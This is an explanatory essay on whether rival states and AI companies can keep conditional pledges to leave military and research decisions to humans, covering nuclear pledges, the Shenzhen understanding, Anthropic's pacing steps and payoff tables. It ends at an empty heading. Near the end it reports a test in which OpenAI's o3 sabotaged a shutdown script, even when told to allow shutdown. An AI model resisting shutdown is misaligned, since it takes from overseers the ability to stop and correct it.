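# Can rivals sustain mutual restraint on delegating decisions to AI?

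## What it means to delegate decisions to AI, and what a conditional pledge is

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make it or carry it out without human approval. Armed forces have delegated a few narrow decisions to machines for decades, mostly in missile defence. Better AI has increased the number of decisions a state could delegate, and a state that fears a faster rival has a reason to delegate more. Some governments and AI companies have therefore begun to make conditional pledges, in which one party promises to leave certain decisions to humans for as long as its rival does the same. Whether rivals can keep such pledges is disputed.

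A missile attack on a warship shows how much can depend on one decision. At about 11:30 on the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi militants in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. American crews had stopped dozens of earlier missiles with interceptors that hit their targets at least eight miles away. This one got within about a mile, and the Gravely used its Phalanx, a radar-guided, computer-controlled gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, estimated that the missile was travelling at about 600 miles an hour and was some four seconds from the ship when a burst of two or three seconds destroyed it, according to Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A senior defence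 official confirmed the distance and the weapon, but Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that the official would not discuss why the crew had resorted to the gun.

CENTCOM's announcement doesn't mention whether a sailor approved that burst, and the gun can fire with or without approval. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on such weapons in 2023, describes both modes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Normally a human controls the Phalanx directly. When more threats are coming in than a person can track, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode, which engages them faster than any person could. Horowitz still counts this as human judgment, exercised by the commander who authorised the system and the operator who switched modes. That is fair, but the judgment comes earlier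 and covers a whole class of shots. The crew has kept the decision to activate the automatic mode and delegated the decision to fire at each missile. The Phalanx dates from 1980 and owes little to modern AI, but the crew's choice would take the same form with any software.

Whether a person can make the decision depends largely on the time available. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour takes 48 seconds to cover eight miles, which is long enough to ask an officer, but four seconds would be too short.

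### Information, advice and decision

An AI system can contribute to a decision without making it. It can supply information, for instance by sorting radar returns into aircraft, ships and missiles. It can recommend an action, such as which of several missiles to shoot first. Or it can decide and act, as the Phalanx does in automatic mode. The crew has delegated the decision only in this last case.

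The political scientists Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, draw the same line for the decision to go to war. They distinguish decision-support systems, which offer predictions or recommendations to leaders who make the final decision, from automated self-defence, where the machine's own response could begin the war. Their examples of automated self-defence include autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate, and automatic replies to cyber attacks. In either case, a government that delegated only the response could find itself in a war started by a machine, without ever having chosen to let a machine start one.

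The line is less clear in practice, because an officer who approves every recommendation out of habit (a tendency psychologists call automation bias) only formally makes the decision.

### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but the person watching can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop, engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon, with a human on the loop, lets operators monitor and halt an engagement. A fully autonomous weapon, with the human out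 of the loop, selects and engages targets with no further human action once someone has activated it.

Armies can move one weapon between these categories with a switch. A study of the Patriot air defence missile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), a Washington think tank, describes the weapon in semi-automatic mode as "very much an operator-in-the-loop system" and its automatic mode as altogether different. A supervisor on the loop also needs time to intervene, and one who watches the gun open fire on a missile four seconds away has too little to use the veto.

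Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary because it implies continuous oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. Nobody can call back a missile that finds its own target after launch, for example. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Directive 3000.09, although senior officers sometimes cite it as a rule. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can meet that standard by authorising a mission. Other governments use the words in their own ways. The Congressional Research Service finds no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers this lack of agreement a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

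Unclear terms can undermine pledges between rivals. If two governments both promise "human control", one may mean that a person approves each shot, and the other that a general approved the operation that morning. A government could then keep its promise as it understands it and still appear to its rival to be cheating.

### Why one force sits at several points

Armed forces decide what role a human plays separately for each kind of decision. American forces have delegated most in missile defence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot among the weapons that can engage targets, under defined conditions, without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. According to CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* with Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, Aegis grew out of the Navy's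 need to handle many anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once. Speed was one reason to automate, and another is that the sky around a ship is a simple environment. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well.

Choosing targets on land is much harder, since software that can recognise a bomber may be unable to judge whether a particular person is a combatant. The land systems that have drawn most attention, including those Israel has used in Gaza, recommend targets to human officers. Even so, critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may be too fast for the people who are supposed to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

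Directive 3000.09, which contains the Pentagon's best-known rules on autonomy, does not cover cyber operations, where an automatic reply could go out before any official knows of the attack. For nuclear weapons, by contrast, the US government committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to begin or end their use. Horowitz thinks the phrase "human in the loop" arguably makes sense for nuclear weapons, though he dislikes it everywhere else.

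AI companies face the question of how much to delegate in their own research. A model can write code that a scientist asked for, propose the next experiment, or choose and run experiments itself, up to training its successor. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), Meta lists autonomous AI research among the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control.

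Chin and colleagues also offer a reason to set limits separately for each decision. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A navy that no longer decides on each shot can still decide whether to fight. But losing control at a lower level can also weaken control at a higher one. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that if machines control escalation, a small accident of the kind that happens in every military operation could grow into a catastrophe before anyone has time to step in. A pledge that covers only the highest-level decisions may therefore protect less than it appears to.

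### The rivals, and the kinds of restraint

The rivals that matter most are the United States and China. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Other military powers watch the two closely. American AI companies are rivals with one another on a smaller scale, and several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have agreed to make their models available for American defence work.

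Restraint means not delegating a decision although one could. It comes in several kinds:

- **Unilateral restraint** does not depend on what anyone else does. In 2018 Google published a commitment not to design AI for weapons; by Erskine and Miller's account it removed the commitment in February 2025.
- **Conditional restraint** lasts as long as the rival's does. American officials come close to this on lethal autonomous weapons, which US policy permits: they have said that the country may be compelled to develop them if competitors do.
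- **Tacit restraint** has no written agreement behind it. The United States and the Soviet Union apparently held back in this way on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons.
- **Formal restraint** rests on a text, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the same two governments signed to avoid miscalculation between them.

The labels can overlap, since a conditional pledge may be tacit or formal, but a conditional pledge differs in how much it requires of the parties. Google could keep its promise by monitoring only itself. A state whose promise depends on China's conduct has to find out what China is doing. It also has to keep its own ability to delegate in reserve, because the prospect that it would delegate too gives China a reason to comply. To China, that reserve may look much like preparation for a breach.

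### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this trap the security dilemma. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described how it arises among groups that live alongside one another with no higher authority over them. Even if none of them wants conquest, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to be safe. That makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". He thought it was as old as human society and that the atomic stand-off of his own day was its extreme form.

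In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping also threatened states with coasts or colonies, whatever Britain intended. Delegation could work in the same way. Software that lets a fleet fire fast enough to survive a salvo may also let it attack faster, and a rival's planners have to allow for both. In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell the two apart. CNAS writes that militaries could take humans out of the loop to keep pace with an adversary "even if they would rather not". Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how his country would respond if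 its competitors' machines proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad".

### Four outcomes

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to delegate a decision to AI or hold back. Game theorists label one side's payoffs from the four possible outcomes T (temptation) when it alone delegates, R (reward) when both hold back, P (punishment) when both delegate, and S (the sucker's payoff) when only the rival delegates. The table gives these payoffs, with higher numbers for outcomes that side prefers. The same table applies to the rival, with the roles reversed.

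| | The rival holds back | The rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **This side delegates** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Two rivals who each choose once whether to delegate decisions to AI or hold back can face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a side gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If the rival delegates, it gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. Each side therefore does better by delegating whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. These numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters for a one-time choice.

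Lowering T to 2 produces a different game. A lone delegator now does worse than it would under mutual restraint, so holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back. Delegating is still the best reply to a rival that delegates. Jervis and others call this the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers to cooperate, but one who doesn't trust the others will chase the rabbit.

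Governments ranked outcomes this way long before game theory. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and end up where they started. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that it left out the fourth possibility, that neither side would build, which is the cell marked R. A ministry that considers only the outcomes in which somebody delegates will likewise always conclude that it should delegate.

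Some people expect competition to end restraint, others expect rivals to maintain it out of self-interest, and others think it can last only where a rival would catch cheating in time. These groups disagree about the numbers in this table.

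## What governments and AI companies have promised by December 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have formally endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, or at least over the decision to use them. Governments have promised much less about other weapons, and the best-known promise, which Presidents Trump and Xi made to each other in Shenzhen in November 2026, isn't in writing. The limits on using AI to build better AI come from companies.

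No outside body checks any of the governments' promises in the table below, and none is worded to depend on what a rival does. The nuclear entries come from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. "Treaty review" means the conference where members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it.

| Promise | Who made it | What people are to control | Form |
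|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper for the treaty review, August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Written |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States and, by May 2026, 54 other countries | No single decision; general principles for responsible use | Written, non-binding |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit, 2024 | About 60 countries | Same nuclear wording as the 2022 paper | Written, non-binding |
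| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | United States, China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Written, in a summary of the meeting |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems" | Written |
| Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Formal statement |
| Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Pakistan | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Written |
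| Report for the treaty review, May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing" the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Written |
| Report for the treaty review, 2026 | Russia | "the field of nuclear weapons", in which human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Written |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | "major military actions" | Spoken |

The fact sheet lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

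### Nuclear weapons

The American, British and French promise of 2022 covers far more than what Biden and Xi affirmed two years later. Suppose a satellite detects heat that may come from a missile launch. Software classifies the signal, officers judge whether an attack is under way, the president hears their judgment and decides, and crews authenticate the order and fire. The 2022 promise applies to "informing and executing" the decision, so people have to control every critical step in this sequence. Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so a government could let software run its warning system unsupervised and carry out the president's order without departing from what they affirmed.

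The gap matters because a president under attack may have only minutes to decide. A president with no time to question a warning will probably act on it, so the software that produced it will have made much of the decision. Even the broader wording allows this, since each government judges for itself which actions are "critical".

American wording has also shifted. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 keeps the human in the loop and adds "in all cases", but drops the phrase about critical actions. The new text could be stricter, because it allows no exceptions, or looser, because one person somewhere in the chain might satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old policy, which is probably what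 its drafters meant. Congress wrote a narrower version into the defence authorisation act for 2025. It protects the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the President's decisions but does not mention informing them.

Under the Pentagon's definition of "human in the loop", an operator selects the targets. This fits a missile launcher but is hard to apply to software that interprets radar data for a president. There is no target to authorise in that case, so the definition leaves open what the human has to do.

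Russia and China chose vaguer language. Giving human judgment a "decisive role" still allows machines lesser roles, which the Russian government did not list. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, but it would be more convincing if Russia had supported negotiating a treaty that could define the terms.

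The Chinese government wrote in its white paper that humans should bear "ultimate responsibility", and the passage does not single out nuclear weapons. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than approval, because a ship's captain is responsible for every shot the Phalanx gun fires in automatic mode, including shots that nobody approved.

China had earlier refused the broader nuclear wording. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that repeated the language of the 2022 paper. China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, and the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. American officials had already said that China would not commit to keeping nuclear decisions with humans. Two months after the summit, Xi affirmed the narrower principle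 with Biden. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributes the change to a year of grinding diplomacy, and the narrower wording may have made agreement easier.

Neither government has since worked out what the principle requires. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no talks among the main nuclear powers on how to enforce human control. In May, CNAS had urged Trump to hand the subject to experts on both sides, who could settle what keeping the promise would require in practice. Until that is settled, neither side has a standard for accusing the other of cheating.

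### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi extended the subject to conventional war when they met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2026. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who described the understanding on the television channel CNBC on 20 November. Lawder and Chiacu quote him putting it in three ways, which differ a good deal in scope:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
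- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Taken literally, the first would cover every shot from an automatic gun, and it is hard to believe that the two presidents gave up their navies' missile defences in a conversation. The other two are more plausible and much narrower. "Major" has no agreed meaning. A rule about launching operations would not cover a drone that picks its own target during a battle, and it might not cover an automatic reply to a cyber attack.

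"Involved" is also vague. It covers humans in the loop, humans on the loop, and perhaps a general who only approved the plan beforehand.

The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The Chinese account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), says the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and even less specific than Bessent's version. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted a week after Bessent spoke in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

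This understanding is the closest the two main rivals have come to a pledge about conventional weapons, and each side presumably expects the other to reciprocate. But a pledge that depends on reciprocity needs a shared idea of what would end it, and Bessent described none. He said competition over AI would not affect the understanding. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

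The two governments have one related arrangement. In September 2026 the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A channel like this could help with the cases that CNAS raised in May, such as an AI system attacking the wrong computer network or one country's autonomous drone ship colliding with another's. A government could use it to explain that an incident was an accident, but the channel would not let the other government see who or what had made the decision.

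### Declarations, summits and the Geneva talks

Outside the US–China relationship, the agreements on conventional weapons have many supporters but bind them only weakly. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. In May 2026, CNAS counted 54 other supporters and suggested that Trump and Xi could use the declaration's principles as a starting point, which suggests that China is still far from accepting them. Governments that support the declaration keep their weapons and judge their own compliance.

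The United States had also endorsed the Seoul blueprint of 2024. At the next summit in that series, in Spain in February 2026, it and China both declined to sign the closing declaration.

Only the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons could produce a binding rule. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's members met for a review conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

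The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, saying that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

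China's position is harder to classify. Since 2018 its delegates have favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They have defined such weapons very narrowly, for example as systems that nobody can stop once they have started. Few of the weapons that armies are building would meet that definition, so China could support the ban with little effect on its own forces.

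The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an international instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, a choice the members put off until the drafting is done. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to go on talking for a fourteenth year while armies use the weapons.

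Thöni has a point, since the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. But the mandate does not currently require any government to exercise restraint. Any rule would come in 2028 at the earliest, and the United States and Russia would both have to accept it. Activists say that armies have already used drones that strike without human approval in a few conflicts, though not yet widely, so an army that waits for the experts may be used to such weapons by the time they report.

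### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have made more precise promises than governments, but about a different decision, which is how much of the work of building the next AI model to give to the current one. Researchers call using AI models to improve their successors recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats it as a matter of degree. Companies have let models write code for years, but he thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and that any company that allowed this would be acting dangerously.

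In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, which mostly concern how a company supervises itself.

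Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which separates the steps Anthropic is taking alone from those he wants the law to require of every company working on the most advanced models.

| Subject | What Anthropic is doing alone | What Amodei wants the law to require of all |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps improve its successors | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could lengthen it |
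| Outside evaluators inside the company | Has begun working with them | Mandatory, with roughly the access of an employee |
| Training | Delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January | A risk assessment before each new frontier model; government power to block dangerous training |
| Release | Paused general release of new advanced models | Testing by public agencies or bodies they license; government power to block a release |

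The waits come closest to a limit on delegation, but their scope is narrow. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wording still allows the company to use the new model for other work, including safety research, and to keep using older models for capabilities research. It does not require a person to approve anything when the wait ends. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. In *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), the software developer Manton Reece says he thinks even two weeks would limit the loop in which each model helps build its successor.

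Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimates have wide margins of error, and Lifland calls it generous to assume that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement to a model. In the same model, the training delay adds only two or three days because other research continues.

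The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that six more generations of models separate today's from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. The second assumption favours Anthropic, but Häggström still considers the result hopelessly inadequate.

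Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept such a promise. When StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and was presenting the normal gap before the next one as restraint. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The embedded evaluators could give a better answer. Amodei wants the law to have them verify that a company's safety practices work as described. If Anthropic's evaluators can already do that, its pledge is subject to a check that no government has accepted for its own pledge.

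On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The education researcher Stephen Downes, in a 2026 commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but how firm a movable limit is depends on who decides when to move it. Altman and Brockman offer their principles as a starting point for shared standards and do not set a fixed ceiling that OpenAI will observe on its own.

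### Which company promises depend on rivals

Anthropic's 14-day wait, its training delay and its use of outside evaluators do not depend on what other companies do. Amodei calls them "voluntary and unilateral". His reasons include a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice spreads because others have to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, a unilateral promise can lead rivals to adopt the same practice without an agreement. This seems more likely to work for a practice that attracts staff than for one that makes a company lose its lead.

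Amodei recommends the 60-to-90-day wait as law for the whole industry but has adopted a wait of only 14 days for Anthropic. Häggström concludes that Amodei will not accept the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and the rest will do the same. He thinks this is morally indefensible, because a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei does not state such a condition in those words. Still, the difference between 14 days and 60 is a fair measure of how much more restraint he will recommend when it also binds his competitors.

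He promises to stop altogether in one case, if Anthropic comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, and this condition does not depend on what rivals do. Otherwise he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks.

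## The view that competition will defeat restraint

Amodei's concern about losing a three-month lead is a small example of a general argument that whoever holds back in a contest falls behind, so nobody holds back for long. People who apply this argument to states may well agree that both rivals would be better off if neither delegated decisions to AI, but they think waiting for a human would put either one at too great a disadvantage if the other didn't wait.

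### The argument from speed

Suppose two fleets meet, one where an officer approves each shot and one where software fires without approval. If the software is nearly as accurate as the officer, the second fleet will usually hit first. The first fleet's admiral can foresee this and drop the approvals before the battle. The second fleet's admiral expects that and so has no reason to introduce them. Both fleets then delegate out of fear, even if neither admiral wanted to.

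Robert Work asked about competitors whose machines decide faster. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this situation a classic security dilemma. Some Chinese scholars have hypothesised that it could lead to a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. American writers call a similar future "hyperwar", the subject of a 2017 article by John Allen and Amir Husain. Scharre thinks political leaders would struggle to limit or end such a war, because their own forces would be acting faster than those leaders could decide.

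He compares it to high-frequency trading, in which programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. No regulator has that power over the United States and China, so they would have to agree on a circuit breaker themselves.

Firms face a similar pressure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. Competition then rewards firms that deploy systems without checking them. Automating junior work also removes the practice that makes people good at checking. If software took over routine targeting, an army could likewise end up with few officers able to question it.

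The US government has made speed a matter of policy. In a January 2026 memo to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a system does what people intend). He was mostly concerned with how fast the Pentagon adopts software, not how fast that software operates in combat. But hasty adoption makes delegation riskier, because armed forces have less time to test the systems to which they delegate decisions. Elise Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, expects fast decision-making to be decisive and notes that this emphasis on speed tends to push multinational norms into the background.

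Scharre nonetheless denies that there is an AI arms race in the strict sense. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which reserves the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, at more than 10% a year compared with a historical average of 4% to 5%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

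That figure is now old, but even a current one would not show whether restraint can last, because removing a human approval can take almost no effort. On a Patriot battery, it takes a switch. Scharre himself accepts that there could be an "arms race in speed", in the looser sense biologists use when predators and prey drive each other to adapt with no lasting gain for either. He objects to using the term in its stricter sense partly because leaders who believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing.

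### One round of the game

The argument from speed explains why a state would delegate if it expected its rival to, which means preferring P = 1 to S = 0 in the payoff table. A prisoner's dilemma also requires the state to prefer T = 4 to R = 3, so that it would delegate even if it fully trusted its rival not to.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The average payoffs are:

- **Delegating:** 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
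- **Holding back:** 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Delegating is better by exactly 1, whatever the value of p. A bare promise can only raise p, the state's confidence that its rival will hold back. Delegating therefore remains the better choice in a single round, even if each government fully believes the other's promise.

A conditional promise doesn't help either. Suppose one state moves first, and the other has promised to hold back if the first visibly does. If the first state holds back, the second gets 3 by keeping its promise and 4 by breaking it, so it breaks it. The first state can foresee this, so it delegates.

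Breaking the promise would have to carry a penalty, c, which is zero for a bare promise. Suppose a state incurs the penalty only if it delegates while its rival holds back, since a conditional pledge no longer binds a state whose rival has delegated. T then falls to 4 − c. If c is greater than 1, T is below R, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The penalty could come from allies, from voters, or, if the two states expect to play again, from the rival's retaliation.

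The view also assumes that T exceeds R, which critics dispute. Delegation has drawbacks, and Scharre points out that armed forces want to trust their weapons and keep control of their troops. Suppose accidents and lost control reduce a delegating state's payoff by x, whatever its rival does. Its advantage from delegating then shrinks from 1 to 1 − x. If x is greater than 1, each state does better by holding back whatever its rival does, and neither needs a pledge. The case for inevitable delegation therefore depends on x being less than 1.

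The American military's record suggests that it will tolerate a fairly large x. According to Scharre, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020. The V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, crashed four times during development and killed 30 people, and the Pentagon kept developing it. Under time pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19. The Pentagon could absorb these losses, but a machine that started a war by mistake could cause far greater ones, and there is no accident record from which to estimate that risk.

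Writing the payoffs down can make them look better established than they are. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models choose in strategic games. In one scenario, which an AI model wrote to fit the prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous strike drones. Accelerating alone brings "a decisive edge in the air", and accepting limits alone is the minister's worst outcome. When the researchers had a model match 604 AI risks involving several parties to the games that could plausibly describe them, each risk fitted about three games on average. Anyone who calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma is assuming that T exceeds R.

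### A technology that inspectors cannot count

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, July 2026) gives one reason to make that assumption. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means to get them. If so, each government wants an advantage over the other as well as protection from it, and T is likely to exceed R for both.

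They think an arms control agreement would hurt the United States because only one side would obey it. American law would make American companies comply, "more or less", while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. In the payoff table, the United States could never get R = 3. It would get S = 0 if it signed and P = 1 if it refused.

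Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspections could not solve this because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". Inspectors can count missiles, but AI depends on computing time, engineers, electricity and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), all of which also have civilian uses. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their article from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

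They also note that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and that the other parties knew but did not enforce it. They say the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of complying with arms control treaties, while American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States. They argue that rather than negotiate, the United States should deny China chips, cloud computing and expertise, and develop AI "as quickly as possible".

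Dodge and Hochberg's case is stronger against treaties that limit AI itself than against pledges to keep humans involved in certain decisions. A government could require human approval for every strike and still build the best models in the world. It would not have to let anyone count its computers, although a rival would still need some way to check that the approvals were real. The claim that only Americans would be bound also depends on the type of agreement. A treaty might be enforceable in American courts, but the Shenzhen understanding is only spoken, and Trump could abandon it as easily as Xi could.

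The Versailles example does little to support the point about inspection. The other parties knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, which better inspection would not have changed.

Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence also weakens the assumption that T exceeds R. They describe a 2025 test in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in seven of 100 runs when told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI-based arms are developing "a mind of their own". If they are right, a state that delegates alone is taking a serious risk, and following their advice to go as fast as possible would increase it.

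### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

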